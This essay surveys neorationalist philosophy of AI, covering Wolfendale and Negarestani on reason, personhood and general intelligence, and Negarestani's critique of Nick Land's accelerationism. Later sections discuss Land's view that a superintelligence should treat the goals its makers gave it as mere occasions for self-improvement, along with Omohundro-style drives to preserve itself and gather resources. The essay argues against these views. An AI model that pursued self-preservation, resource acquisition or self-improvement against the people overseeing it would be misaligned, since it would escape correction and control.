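# Pete Wolfendale, Reza Negarestani and neorationalist inhumanism about artificial intelligence

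## What neorationalists mean by reason and the inhuman

Neorationalism is a programme in contemporary philosophy whose main figures are Ray Brassier, Reza Negarestani and Peter Wolfendale. They defend reason but deny that anyone has intuitive insight into how it works. They see reasoning as a social practice whose rules the participants can criticise and change, and which is not inherently limited to humans. This leads them to rationalist inhumanism, the view that to be human is to be committed to reason, that this commitment may require us to revise everything else about ourselves, and that non-humans, including machines, could take it up. They therefore disagree with the philosopher Nick Land, who welcomes runaway machine intelligence, and with the forecast that a superintelligence will probably destroy us.

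### Wolfendale and his circle

Wolfendale is an independent philosopher in the North East of England. Newson (2026) reports in *Artificial reason*, a review for the journal Radical Philosophy, that Wolfendale lost his university post when the philosophy department at Newcastle collapsed. Much of his work since then has appeared in social media threads and on his blog, Deontologistics. He describes himself on Urbanomic's page *Peter Wolfendale* as "a heretical Platonist, an unorthodox Kantian, and a minimalist Hegelian", and adds that "rationalist" will do.

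Wolfendale's first book, *Object-Oriented Philosophy* (2014), criticizes Graham Harman for extending to all objects the limit that Kant placed on human knowledge. Kant held that we never know a thing as it is in itself, and Harman holds that no other object does either. *Objects and Objections* (Mackay and Wolfendale) records the example Wolfendale gave at the book's launch, that a laptop and the table under it can never know each other. The human subject becomes one object among many. Wolfendale argues that a metaphysics is worth something to other disciplines only if it constrains what they may say, and he complains that Harman's merely gives them a new vocabulary. In his later work, he again demands that ideas bind the people who hold them.

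*The Revenge of Reason* (Wolfendale, 2025) collects fifteen years of essays and interviews, with a preface by Brassier. In a 2026 summary of the book, Wolfendale says that what matters about reason is the ability to keep revising the rules by which we think. He says its practical counterpart is autonomy, the capacity to question and revise one's own goals. He cites the mathematical physicist Jonathan Gorard, who had always been the cleverest person in the room until he struggled with a problem that a fellow student solved at once. Gorard concluded that he was not "that guy" and felt free to leave pure mathematics for the applied problems he preferred.

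Urbanomic publishes both books. It also published *#Accelerate* (Mackay and Avanessian, 2014), a reader on the idea that radicals should speed up the upheavals of capitalism instead of resisting them. The reader includes Negarestani's "The Labour of the Inhuman", Brassier's "Prometheanism and its Critics" and an essay by Land. Wolfendale did not contribute, though Negarestani thanks him in the notes to the original version of his essay. Brassier had earlier spoken alongside Harman at the conference on speculative realism that Parıldar mentions in a review of Wolfendale's first book.

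### Reason without intuition

Other people chose the name "neorationalism", but Wolfendale accepts it in *On Neorationalism* (2018), now the introduction to the 2025 book, and looks for a commitment that might justify it. "Reason is not what you think it is," he writes. He settles on the view that we have no faculty of rational intuition, meaning a power to simply see that something must be true, and that we have no intuitive grasp of what reason is, what it can do or where its limits are.

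This is an odd thing for a rationalist to say. Descartes, Leibniz and Spinoza built on truths they thought the intellect could grasp directly, and Descartes also thought that a mind has direct access to its own contents and workings. Wolfendale breaks with all three because of his commitment to the theory of computation and the mathematical logic it came from. Bertrand Russell showed that, contrary to intuition, some descriptions do not pick out a set of the things that fit them. The set of all sets that are not members of themselves, for example, would belong to itself if and only if it did not. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statement neither proved nor refuted, provided a mechanical procedure can list the axioms. Alan Turing then defined exactly what a mechanical procedure is, and showed that none can tell, for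 every program, whether that program will ever stop.

These people used reasoning to find limits of reasoning that introspection had never revealed. Turing's work also matters to Wolfendale because once we can describe a piece of reasoning exactly, something other than a human brain can carry it out. In 2018 he thought we had built only fragments of artificial rational agents, but that these were fragments of things like us. He calls himself a computationalist, though in a later commentary on *The Revenge of Reason* (2026) he rejects the picture of the mind as software on the brain's hardware. He says that metaphor comes from the devices on our desks, not from the mathematics.

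If people never simply see that a conclusion follows, their trust in a proof needs another justification. A rule of inference is not enough, because applying it would require another rule, and so on without end. Negarestani (2014), in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II*, takes this regress, which comes from Wittgenstein, to show that reasoning cannot begin from explicit rules. On his account, people first learn to reason by doing it and correcting one another, and only later write down the rules they have been following. This gives training the role that classical rationalists gave to intuition, but leaves open whether some of what we call intuition is a result of that training.

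The name is also easily confused with the "rationalists" of the website LessWrong, a community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on human error and has shaped much of the debate about AI risk. Its members tend to measure thinking against an ideal agent, who adjusts beliefs by the laws of probability and chooses the action with the best expected outcome by its own standards. In another 2026 piece on *The Revenge of Reason*, Wolfendale argues against an ideal of this kind, although the targets he names are neoliberal philosophy, economics and rational choice theory. The ideal agent can think about everything without effort, so more information is always better. For real agents, each choice takes attention, and a mass of trivial choices can leave them too little to consider how they want to live.

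LessWrong writers know that minds are limited, so this cannot be the whole disagreement. They and the neorationalists differ more over what reason is for. If rationality is skill at reaching goals, it does not judge the goals themselves, but neorationalists want reason to judge them too. Urbanomic's description of *The Revenge of Reason* refers more rudely to "self-appointed secular priests of rationality", but does not name them.

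### The practice of giving reasons

Most of the neorationalist account of reason comes from two American philosophers, Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom. A smoke alarm responds to smoke and may be faulty, but it makes no claim that it could retract. If a woman responds to smoke by shouting "Fire!", we can ask her how she knows, and she ought to take it back if someone shows her the burnt toast. Her shout has a place in what Sellars called the space of reasons, the practice in which people justify, challenge and correct claims and actions.

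Brandom builds a theory of meaning, called inferentialism, on that practice. It holds that the meaning of a sentence is its role in giving and asking for reasons. To understand "That is a whale" is to know that it implies the animal is a mammal, rules out its being a fish, and is supported by the sight of a blowhole. A parrot trained to say "whale" at the right moments would know none of this. As Newson explains the theory, language lets us work out the consequences of our beliefs and remove conflicts among them, and this revision has no final stage because we can always extend a language.

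Sapience is the capacity to grasp concepts and be answerable to reasons, as opposed to sentience, the capacity to feel. In *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I*, Negarestani (2014) describes the difference as one between acknowledging a law and merely being bound by it. A dog trained to stop at the kerb stops because of its training. A pedestrian can treat the red light as a rule, and so can defy it or argue that it should not hold up an ambulance. Negarestani places the difference in function rather than structure, and allows that sentience and sapience lie on a continuum.

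That makes Negarestani a functionalist, someone who defines a mind by what it does. A water clock and a quartz watch share no parts, but both tell the time. His version differs from that of early AI, which took thinking to be the manipulation of symbols, and from the behavioural version, which looked only for regularities in behaviour. He asks what one must be able to do to count as reasoning, and he bets that the answer breaks down into simpler abilities, none of which is yet reasoning. If it does, we can automate reason by building those abilities and combining them. He defends this bet partly by pointing to the alternative, the belief that thought contains something nobody could ever construct, which he regards as mysticism. A reader who also rejects mysticism may still want to see the breakdown carried out before accepting that it is possible.

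### Being human as a commitment

Negarestani applies these ideas to the word "human" in the two parts of "The Labor of the Inhuman". He argues that the word, as a biological label, implies nothing about how we should act. It has such implications only among creatures who can enter the space of reasons, say "we", and hold one another to what they say, so he concludes that being human is a commitment.

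To commit oneself to something is to take on whatever follows from it, foreseen or not, and someone who refuses to ask "what else?" has committed to very little. Suppose a slaveholder signs a statement in 1776 that all men are created equal (the example is not Negarestani's). Whatever he meant by it, he has endorsed a premise that implies that his own slaveholding is wrong, and once somebody points out the conflict, he is obliged to resolve it. He cannot deduce all the consequences in advance, because they depend partly on what he learns later. The reasoning Negarestani has in mind is non-monotonic, which means that new premises can cancel a conclusion, as they never can in a deductive proof. If Tweety is a bird, then presumably Tweety flies, but we withdraw that conclusion when we learn that Tweety is a penguin.

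The same argument applies to humanity as to equality. Whoever commits to being human commits to following reasons where they lead, and some may be reasons to change what we take a human being to be. Negarestani borrows Michel Foucault's image of a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea, and adds that later portraits may keep so few familiar traits that we would wonder whether to call them human. He calls carrying this commitment through "inhumanism", and regards it as humanism practised in full.

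The argument shows that no human trait is exempt from criticism, but not that criticism will overturn very much, so it does not support Negarestani's talk of a "revisionary catastrophe". Newson raises a different objection, against Wolfendale, which applies here too. We support access to hormones and surgery because they promise to reduce distress and advance equality, and we object to software that makes pornographic images of real people. Such judgments draw on facts about our bodies, desires and social life as they now are. Someone who holds all of this open to revision seems to have nothing left to guide their judgments. Negarestani does care about facts, and writes that "prescription without description is whim". But while we can learn from facts about our constraints what we can do, he can only refer us to the norms already implicit in our practices when we ask what we should want,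 and have us criticise them and make better ones.

Negarestani's definition of the human also lets him answer essentialist humanism and antihumanism together. *The Inhuman (shortened version)* calls them "two faces of the same coin". An essentialist humanist believes that we have a fixed nature, from biology or from God, and may conclude that nobody should tamper with the genome. An antihumanist believes that science has shown this nature to be nothing special, and concludes that thought should stop treating the human as a measure. Both move from an account of what we are to a demand about what we should do, and the demand relies on a capacity for norms that the account left out. This objection applies to anyone who ends with a "should", but not to an antihumanist who only describes how the idea of man arose and might vanish, which is roughly what Foucault did when he compared man to a face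 drawn in sand.

If being human amounts only to rational agency, then anything that has such agency can count as human, "whether an animal or a machine", and we would owe it freedom. In a note at the start of the same summary, Negarestani says he now has critical objections to the piece, which he leaves for another occasion. But he has kept its central claims. He restates them in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), on the website Triple Ampersand, where he focuses on procedures rather than mostly on waves and catastrophes, as he once did. He says a creature that can revise itself can make better errors as easily as better truths, so it needs counterargument, replication and institutions through which others can show it to be wrong. This partly answers the worry about steering.

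### How an animal came to reason

Wolfendale reaches a similar position through natural history. In *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens*, he asks what should replace the old picture of man as the rational animal, now that biology, critical theory, technology and environmental crisis have eroded it. Critical posthumanists such as Donna Haraway and Rosi Braidotti dissolve the oppositions that supported this picture, including those between body and mind and between nature and culture. As Wolfendale sees it, they free our animality from the constraints of rationality and tend to end up finding agency in matter itself. Transhumanists, among whom he counts Hans Moravec and Nick Bostrom, want to enhance human beings through technology while keeping much of the humanist ideal of self-cultivation. Posthumanists call them naive or hubristic, and Wolfendale grants some truth in this. He proposes to reverse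 the posthumanist formula by freeing our rationality from the constraints of animality.

Wolfendale builds on Kant. Where Descartes had asked what sort of substance could have thoughts, Kant asked what it takes to count as responsible for whether one's thoughts are correct. Responsibility is a status that different sorts of thing might hold. Wolfendale still has to explain how an ordinary animal came to hold it, and he limits himself to starting from capacities that the partisans of animality would accept.

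He starts with drives, causal systems that turn varying inputs into correlated outputs. A plant's roots, for example, find water through feedback loops of hormones, without a map of the soil. An animal has many drives, which can conflict. Simulation begins when some part of the animal pools information from the drives into a single store, in a common format that all of them can use. The animal then has something like a representation of its surroundings. Control begins when it also represents itself and its own movements within those surroundings. It can then select a behaviour, rather than only strengthen or damp an impulse.

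All this is still parochial, because evolution fitted each species, including ours, to a narrow range of problems. Humans are good with faces and medium-sized objects. Wolfendale uses the frame problem, a long-standing difficulty in AI, to show what language adds. Early researchers tried to make machines act by deriving plans from sentences. To cook an omelette, such a machine needs to know that heat sets egg, but also that the rain outside, the colour of the pan, the day of the week and endless other things don't affect the egg. A human cook never considers these things because they play no part in the cook's habits.

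Wolfendale takes this as support for linguistic accounts of intelligence, though it could also be read as a reason to give up on them. The machine is overwhelmed by irrelevant information because any sentence may in principle bear on any other. Animal skills lack this openness, which allows us to state an assumption hidden in a habit and then change it. He calls this "un-framing" a problem.

In his account, language grew out of simple communication and tool use. Bees dance to show where food is, and crows shape twigs into tools. Early humans went further and broke tasks into parts that they could improve, copy and teach separately, so that a group and its tools came to store solutions that no single brain had evolved to find. Words were at first more tools for such tasks. Later, people began to use words outside these tasks. They could state a fact without giving an order, and they developed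 norms about which statements support which others.

Wolfendale illustrates what this made possible with the difference between weight and mass. Everyone has a feel for weight, which evolution tuned to the surface of the Earth. We grasp mass through its place in a set of inferences, above all Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration, *F = ma*. A stone with a mass of 10 kilograms weighs about 98 newtons on Earth, where falling bodies accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, and about 16 newtons on the Moon, where they accelerate at 1.6. An astronaut who relied on her feel for weight would misjudge the stone on the Moon. If she reasons from its mass, she can calculate before leaving Earth that it will weigh about a sixth as much there, and that accelerating it sideways at 2 metres per second squared takes 20 newtons in either place, ignoring friction.

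The example shows what un-framing can do, but not how a reasoner facing many sentences that might matter decides which ones do. Wolfendale himself says that rational thought rests on animal cognition without absorbing all of it, and presumably the old heuristics still select most of what is relevant. Reason may then need some animal endowment, though not any particular one.

Newson doubts that the line between animals and us is as sharp as Wolfendale claims. Some theorists who treat cognition as prediction corrected by error find a minimal sense of good and bad in all living matter, even in a slime mould moving towards glucose. Newson therefore asks why reasoners shouldn't form a continuum, with more or less autonomy. Wolfendale's stages allow for degrees, but the slime mould fits his description of a drive well enough, and it cannot justify its route. Newson's point about language models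 is stronger. Wolfendale denies that they grasp the inferences they produce, so fluent speech cannot be the mark of reason, and he needs to explain what is.

Language and technology also changed the species that acquired them. From *Homo habilis* to *Homo sapiens*, living with tools and language favoured bodies and brains that were better at learning from culture. This is the "reformatting" in Wolfendale's title. He concludes that reason's tie to our biology is a historical accident. One species came to follow the norms of inference, and he sees no reason why "entirely alien somatic forms" could not follow much the same norms. But he argues only that this is possible, and from a single case, in which the reasoners had bodies, drives and social lives long before they began to reason.

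## What makes a general intelligence a person

If reason is a practice that non-humans could join, anyone who wants to build a reasoning machine needs to know what the machine must be able to do. Negarestani (2018) addresses this question at length in *Intelligence and Spirit*. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an artificial agent with at least all the human capacities for thought and action. He considers AGI a philosophical problem because he thinks researchers who ask how to build a mind have not settled what they mean by a mind.

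At the book's launch in New York, Negarestani and his editor, Mackay, discussed the ambiguity of the word "mind". Negarestani, a former systems engineer, thinks it is ambiguous in the way "hardness" is. An engineer who wants to know how hard a metal beam is has to specify a scale, because hardness means one thing for the whole beam and another for its crystals. "Mind" likewise covers many processes on many levels, each of which needs its own models, and he doesn't expect any single model to explain them all.

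### Building a mind in stages

Negarestani argues that an AGI should match human beings in function but may differ from them in structure. In *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI*, a talk that shares its title with part of the book, he lists some of these functions. The agent must be able to revise itself, weigh values, act on objective knowledge, and negotiate with others or even threaten and plot against them.

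He adds that copying human functions is not enough, since we may mistake an accident of human experience for something every mind needs. For example, we feel time flow from past to future, but he argues that we cannot infer from this that time itself flows. A designer who gave a machine the same feeling might be copying a human quirk. At the launch he made fun of the ambition to build a machine that makes coffee people like, asking why an AGI would care what tastes good to humans.

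Negarestani takes the basic capacities from Kant, who asked how objective knowledge is possible and answered by describing what any knower must be able to do. Kant divided the mind's work into three "syntheses". In the synthesis of apprehension, the mind sorts a jumble of impressions into places and moments. In the synthesis of reproduction, it carries earlier impressions forward to form a stable image. In the synthesis of recognition, it applies a concept, a rule by which all these impressions count as views of one thing. Negarestani compares this with building a toy robot out of Lego. The blocks correspond to the impressions, and the picture of the finished robot corresponds to the concept. The picture determines which blocks belong together and how, as the concept does for impressions.

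Negarestani finds Kant's knower parochial because it is a single subject with fixed faculties. He takes from Hegel the idea of Geist, mind or spirit understood as the self-correcting activity of agents who hold one another to account. On this view, mind is communal, and it has a history because people change themselves according to what they think they are, which in turn changes how they understand themselves.

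In the middle chapters, Negarestani imagines building such an agent, an automaton he calls K. K starts with simple sensors. Negarestani gives it a perspective in space, then memory and a sense of time. K can now respond to its surroundings and keep track of them, but it has no concepts. It next becomes an infant among agents who already speak, and by interacting with them it learns to structure the world and its own thoughts and actions.

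Negarestani then acknowledges that his thought experiment is circular. K's guardians already have language and concepts, so the experiment assumes the general intelligence it was supposed to construct. In *This I, or We or It, the Thing, Which Speaks*, an extract from the sixth chapter, he says that humans could replace these guardians, which makes the assumption harmless, but that this would still obscure the role of language. He therefore asks how language could arise, moving from an acoustic experiment in producing symbols to syntax, and then to dialogue, which he treats as a kind of computation.

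Language matters so much to Negarestani because an agent without it could not keep track of what its own judgments imply. Gaining that ability is the step from sentience to sapience. His story of K, an imagined agent, lists requirements in a plausible order, but nobody has built K, and the story cannot show that an agent that met them all would think.

### Intelligence and intelligibility

Negarestani wants "intelligence" to mean more than solving problems, which many animals and programs do. A mind, in his sense, also gives its experience a structure that it can understand. An intelligent agent uses that understanding to work out what to think and do, which includes changing itself.

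Such an agent has to make sense of facts, actions and values, and he told Mackay that none of these reduces to the others. A machine that could predict every consequence of closing a hospital (the example is not his) would still need a standard for deciding whether to close it, and the predictions do not contain one. He therefore rejects the idea that superintelligence is a very large amount of power to get things done. "Intelligence that cannot be rendered intelligible is not intelligence," he writes in his 2025 essay for Triple Ampersand. He asks that people be able to reconstruct, contest and correct whatever claims authority over them, not that a machine be transparent in advance. People can admire, fear or obey a system that nobody can question, but they cannot reason with it, and he calls such a system a sovereign.

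Negarestani's position depends partly on how he defines general intelligence. A machine that pursued a fixed goal with great skill and answered to nobody would fall outside his definition, but it would be just as powerful. He has given a reason not to defer to such a machine, but that isn't a reason to think nobody could build one.

### Wolfendale's artificial souls

In "Geist in the Machine", which Aeon published in March 2026, Wolfendale asks whether we could build artificial souls. He begins by distinguishing intelligence, consciousness and personhood, which people conflate when they wonder if a machine could be like us. Intelligence, as AI researchers now use the word, is the capacity to solve problems. Consciousness includes both feeling, such as the pain of sunburn, and understanding, such as grasping that "water" means H2O. A person is someone whose choices deserve respect and who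 is accountable for them.

Something can reason about how to achieve its goals without being a person. A crow that makes a hook to get at grubs seems to reason this way, and so does a chess program that sacrifices its queen to lure an opponent into checkmate. Wolfendale takes both more seriously than a thermostat's "decision" to turn on the boiler. But persons also reason about which goals to have. To explain how, he describes human freedom as a combination of wisdom, creativity and autonomy.

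Wisdom is the capacity to make use of one's intelligence. A wise person breaks a problem into parts, matches each part to a suitable skill and, when she gets stuck, asks whether she has understood the problem. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that could beat the best human chess players, "would never think to flip the board or bribe a judge". The example is a little unfair because AlphaZero can output only legal chess moves, so its keeping to the rules reflects its interface as much as its thinking.

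Creativity is the capacity to invent rules. It is much harder to find a proof than to check one, and harder to write a great novel than to recognise one. Cryptography depends on the same asymmetry, since reading a coded message is easy only for someone who has the key. When there are too many possibilities to search, people use heuristics, shortcuts that rely on simplification or chance and usually work well enough. Everyone's shortcuts differ a little, and Wolfendale thinks taste and style begin in these differences. He also says that no amount of computing power can remove the asymmetry. Most computer scientists believe something close to this, but nobody has proved it. It is closely related to P versus NP, the open question of whether answers that can be checked quickly can always be found quickly.

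Autonomy is the capacity to question one's motivations. A person cannot choose all her motives at once, because she would have no reasons left on which to base the choice. But she is not free if one motive she never questions, such as survival or pleasure, determines all the others. Actual people have many projects, preferences and principles, and revise them when they conflict. For Wolfendale, the self is an ideal that organises this revision, and the ultimate question is who we want to be. He argues in *The Revenge of Reason* that whatever else we want, we should care about freedom and promote it. Newson replies in *Artificial reason* that this gives us a final goal we cannot question, the infinite revision of goals.

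Wolfendale insists that "free action is downstream from free thought". He is arguing against the successors of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who held that machines without bodies and needs would never match us. John Haugeland and John Vervaeke use a regress like Wittgenstein's to argue that no rule can govern every change in the rules of our thinking. They trace the freedom to think differently to an agent's freedom to act. Wolfendale objects that they never explain the mechanism behind the agent's choices. In his account, an agent first becomes able to reconsider problems, then becomes a person by applying this ability to the problem of how to live.

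If he is right, a machine could become a person without feeling hunger or fearing death. But he also says that without the influence of biology and society we would have no reasons to choose at all, so a machine would need some source for its first motives. Training might supply them, as upbringing partly does for a child, though he does not say so.

### The self and the community

This comparison rests on what Wolfendale and Negarestani each say separately, because Wolfendale does not discuss *Intelligence and Spirit* in the Aeon essay. Both think that materials other than brains could support a mind, and both treat personhood as a status that a machine could earn by what it does. Neither believes that the machine would need our instincts. When Mackay asked whether an AGI would require sexuality or some other irrational drive, Negarestani answered, "Grow up!" He complained that people demand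 that machines show emotion even though they cannot yet say what an emotion consists of.

Wolfendale and Negarestani differ more over how something becomes a person. Wolfendale's artificial soul would be somebody in particular, with its own tastes and life, and he values the variety of "peculiar people" that freedom produces. He accepts Hegel's point that people must hold one another accountable, but Newson quotes him as saying only that individual self-transformation depends "to some extent" on collective self-transformation. Negarestani puts the community first, because he thinks something becomes an agent only by entering a shared space of thought. He therefore emphasizes procedures of correction in his 2025 essay.

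Wolfendale and Negarestani would differ over a machine that questioned its goals for a thousand years with nobody to contradict it. By Wolfendale's definition of autonomy, it could be a person. Negarestani would ask how it could tell its improvements from its mistakes.

In the Triple Ampersand essay, Negarestani calls the human a "transferable right". He argues that anyone who ascribes rational agency to a machine takes on duties of recognition and non-domination towards it, and must refuse "slavery in new guises". On his view, nobody may use a machine as a tool if it can bind itself by norms, and a machine that cannot do this has no claim to authority over us, even if its admirers call it superintelligent.

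He doesn't say clearly when the duties begin. If they begin when someone ascribes agency to the machine, a company can avoid them by never ascribing it. If they begin when the machine acquires the capacity, someone has to determine whether it has, and the company that profits from using the machine is poorly suited to judge this.

### Machines that began with language

K gets language late, after it has sensors, a place in the world and a memory, whereas language models began with text. "A Darkness unto Itself", a 2026 piece on Triple Ampersand, includes a concession on this point. The site's notice names no author, so the concession may not be Negarestani's. The piece responds to *The Superdark Factory*, a paper by the blogger thejaymo, Marek Poliks and others about a factory that has no people inside and decides what to make, how to make it and why.

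The response still accepts the account in Negarestani's book as a criterion of rational agency. A system can act, and even reorganise itself, without being able to justify what it does or revise it for a reason. But the response no longer accepts the account as a prediction of how AI will develop. Today's systems can get better at operating on their own without the integration of thought that Negarestani associates with sapience.

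This weakens the book less than it might, since a list of what a mind requires is not a forecast, but it makes the list less useful to anyone who wants to know what is coming. In his 2025 remarks on current models, Negarestani also discusses what they lack. He says that engineers can describe a model's origins but the model does not remember them, and that it projects futures it cannot want. Humans also act without fully knowing their origins, but they are still responsible for the direction they take.

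Newson points out that if language models do not make real inferences, as Wolfendale claims, then fluent speech cannot be the mark of reason. Something else must explain how humans understand reasons, perhaps an architecture that brains have and the models lack. But if speech does not show who has it, Wolfendale can no longer be sure that animals lack it, though Newson notes that he has been sure enough to argue against vegetarianism.

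Newson takes the denial from Wolfendale's review of Leif Weatherby's book *Language Machines*, and makes it sound firmer than it is. In the review, *Computation and its Connotations*, on his blog Deontologistics, Wolfendale compares parrots with classifiers, programs that label things such as pictures. He is milder about language models, and says that they capture language as something "pre or proto-cognitive". They learn what sentences imply and what words merely suggest without separating the two. In most contexts "that's strange" and "that's queer" have much the same literal implications, but "queer" has associations that can change the direction of a conversation. Wolfendale thinks this explains why language models have generally been better at keeping up a style than at staying consistent.

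Wolfendale speculates that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, may be learning to separate implication from connotation, especially where their training rewards verifiable results. This suggests a reply to Newson, that reason requires both language and the ability to distinguish what a statement implies from what it merely brings to mind. One could test a model for this ability by rewording an argument so that its associations change but its implications don't, and seeing whether the model's conclusion changes.

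But his reply implies that reason comes in degrees. If a language model can be on its way to cognition, it is hard to see why a crow could not be, and he already grants that the crow seems to reason about its hook. He reserves the power to revise one's goals for persons, and so far nobody has shown that language models have it either.

### Finding answers and framing questions

In the March 2026 Aeon essay, Wolfendale wrote that AI could not yet replace human inquiry. He said language models did not reliably track whether their statements were true or even consistent, and did not go on learning as people do. Even AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had depended on how scientists represented the problem. He said people did the "hard work" of marking out the possible solutions and left the program the "easy work" of searching through them.

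He also expected little novelty from generative systems, because their designers make the outputs coherent by making the systems predictable. This makes it hard for them to be unpredictable without becoming incoherent. The argument is weaker in mathematics, where a proof checker can reject the failures.

By Wolfendale's own standard, a machine that finds an original proof looks creative. He gave finding one as an example of the hard side of the asymmetry, and he also holds that nobody can brute-force mathematics, so he cannot easily attribute such a proof to search. In the review of Weatherby he mentions Fermat's last theorem. Stating it takes only whole numbers, addition and powers, but Andrew Wiles needed elliptic curves and modular forms to prove it. A machine that settles an old problem may have invented concepts of that kind, or it may have combined tools that mathematicians already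 had, and one has to read the proof to find out which. Either way, if mathematicians posed the problem, the proof does not affect his point about framing problems.

He treats framing problems as part of wisdom, which he expects machines to acquire later than creativity. He writes that machines will increasingly invent their own rules and may eventually rework ideas and suggest experiments. Neither capacity entails autonomy, since a machine could do all of this without questioning its goals.

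Inquiry also takes judgement, which Wolfendale treats as the easy side of the asymmetry. Judging is easy where a proof checker can do it, but nobody has an equivalent for a research report. Wolfendale says that it is often unclear what success would look like for a problem such as composing jazz. A machine working on such a problem might have to learn from others that it had gone wrong, as K does from its guardians.

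## The case against Nick Land's accelerationism

Nick Land also expects intelligence to outgrow human beings, but he thinks capitalism will bring this about and sees no reason for anyone to steer it. Land, a British philosopher born in 1962, taught at the University of Warwick, where he and Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit in 1995. He resigned in the late 1990s, later moved to Shanghai, and became a leading writer of the neo-reactionary right, which rejects democracy. The philosopher Vincent Le tells this history in *The no-human future* (2026), an essay for Aeon that QOSHE reposted. According to Le, Land changed sides but always wanted to stop people from thinking that reality revolves around them. In about 1988, Land hoped that a revolt against capitalism would do this. By 1993 he thought capitalism would do it better, by producing a superintelligence that would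 show how limited and accidental our own intelligence is.

Negarestani wrote his first book, *Cyclonopedia* (2008), under Land's influence, as Le (2019) notes in *Spirit in the Crypt*. He is therefore arguing against a view he once held.

### Capitalism as an intelligence

In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land contrasts negative feedback with positive feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback. When a room gets too warm, it turns the heating off, and the temperature falls. Positive feedback occurs when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, which amplifies the same sound repeatedly until it becomes a howl. Land thinks modern history has been driven by positive feedback between commerce and industry. Commerce pays for industry, industry gives commerce more to sell, and both grow. He says this process has no purpose except its own growth, and that humanity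 is its "temporary host".

Land calls the process teleoplexy. People build machines and markets to get things they want, but the growth of these machines and markets gradually becomes the end that everything else serves. In the Triple Ampersand essay, Negarestani quotes Land as saying that teleoplexy is "indistinguishable from intelligence". In *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, d'Ancona reports that Land has put this more bluntly as "capitalism is AI". In 1993, Land described the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space".

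He also trusts the process to decide what is real and what works. A market bankrupts a firm that cannot sell its products, whatever anyone thinks of the firm. In *Crypto-Current*, which he began publishing in draft on his blog in 2018, Land makes a similar claim about Bitcoin. A digital coin is only data, so its owner might copy it and spend it twice. Banks prevent this by keeping the accounts. Bitcoin replaces the bank with a shared ledger, the blockchain. Computers compete to add entries to it by solving puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. Each new block makes the earlier ones harder to reverse, so the passage of time seems to settle which payments were real. Land is excited that this yields "binding decisions without a referee".

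### Against the orthogonality thesis

Land's view of intelligence conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If Bostrom is right, a superintelligence could aim to cure disease or to make paperclips, and its intelligence alone would not lead it to prefer either goal.

Land starts from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's suggestion that advanced AI systems with very different goals would all seek to preserve themselves, use resources efficiently and acquire more of them. Bostrom treats these aims as means, but Land thinks they are the only real ends, and that the greatest of them is intelligence. As Le reconstructs the argument, anyone who wants something must also want the intelligence to get it, so every agent wants intelligence. A machine that understood this would treat the goal its makers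 gave it as just an opportunity to improve itself. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, explains that people who accept the orthogonality thesis object when a means, such as accumulating wealth, becomes an end in itself. Land replies that anyone who deplores this reversal is advocating stupidity.

Land also argues that any intelligence that improves itself will out-compete any that does not. But the orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which would win. Even the winners could include a machine whose final goal is to make paperclips, since it would have good reason to improve itself in order to make more of them. Land could answer that it would waste resources on paperclips while a rival spent everything on getting smarter. But a patient paperclip maker would put off production until it had no rivals left. So competition may well favour self-improvement without making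 it the winner's final goal.

Land also argues from a thought experiment on his blog, in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he cannot foresee. Land thinks that refusing the pill means trusting something more than intelligence as a guide to what is right, which he considers self-defeating. But Gandhi could also study the pill before deciding, or look for a slower way to become more intelligent that let him examine each change in his values as it came.

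### Winning and being right

Negarestani accepts that processes larger than us carry us along, but denies that this gives them the authority of reasons. His reply therefore does not require Land to be wrong about the future. If self-improving machines out-compete all others, it follows that they will survive, but not that they ought to. Negarestani grants that hunting and being hunted probably helped to shape human thought, but denies that this makes predation the standard of good thinking; even cheating at cards depends on rules that distinguish a fair win from a false one.

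He adds that competition always takes place under conditions that favour some competitors over others. He draws on Alexander Bogdanov, a Russian revolutionary who tried to found a general science of organisation. Bogdanov saw that people can remake the environment in which selection happens. A change in patent law, for example, changes which drug companies survive. Land treats the market's results as if reality itself had determined them, and overlooks that people designed the market and could design it differently.

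Land also has to explain why the winners won. Negarestani draws here on Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini's distinction between being selected and being selected *for*. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but natural selection favoured them for the pumping, and the noise came with it. Similarly, a successful company may be intelligently run and also own the only port for a thousand miles. To say that the market selected it for its intelligence, Land has to show that a less intelligently run company with the same port would have failed. The company's success alone doesn't show this, though he might be able to show it in some cases.

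Land often relies on commercial evidence, and Negarestani answers that "price is a signal, not a reason". The price of insulin shows what patients will pay, but not whether they pay that much because insulin is costly to make or because one company controls the supply and they would die without it. To judge the price, we need to know how it came about and what we count as harm.

Negarestani's best illustration is Land's treatment of *Looper*, a time-travel film in which one character advises another to go to China. Land admits that the plot does not stand up to theoretical scrutiny but treats the film as evidence that the future lies with China. Negarestani thinks Land has mistaken the commercial terms of a co-production for a message from the future.

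Land has a serious reply. He thinks anyone who second-guesses the market repeats the mistake of planners who abolish markets. Economists such as Ludwig von Mises argued that without market prices, these planners lack the information they need to decide what resources are worth. But a society can need the information in prices without having to obey them, just as a doctor needs a thermometer but still decides on the treatment. Negarestani would have to say more about how a society could overrule prices without losing that information.

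Negarestani is more decisive about means and ends. Land calls his imagined superintelligence Pythia, after the priestess of the oracle at Delphi. He argues that if everything we want leads through Pythia, "what we really want is Pythia". Negarestani replies that he needs oxygen to write, but what he wants is to write. Land appeals to the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who observed that indirect methods of production can yield more. A fisherman who spends a week making a net may catch more fish than one who starts at once with his hands, but he still makes the net to catch fish. If we could get what we wanted only through Pythia, Negarestani says, the sensible response would be to demand the right to contest that route or find a way around it.

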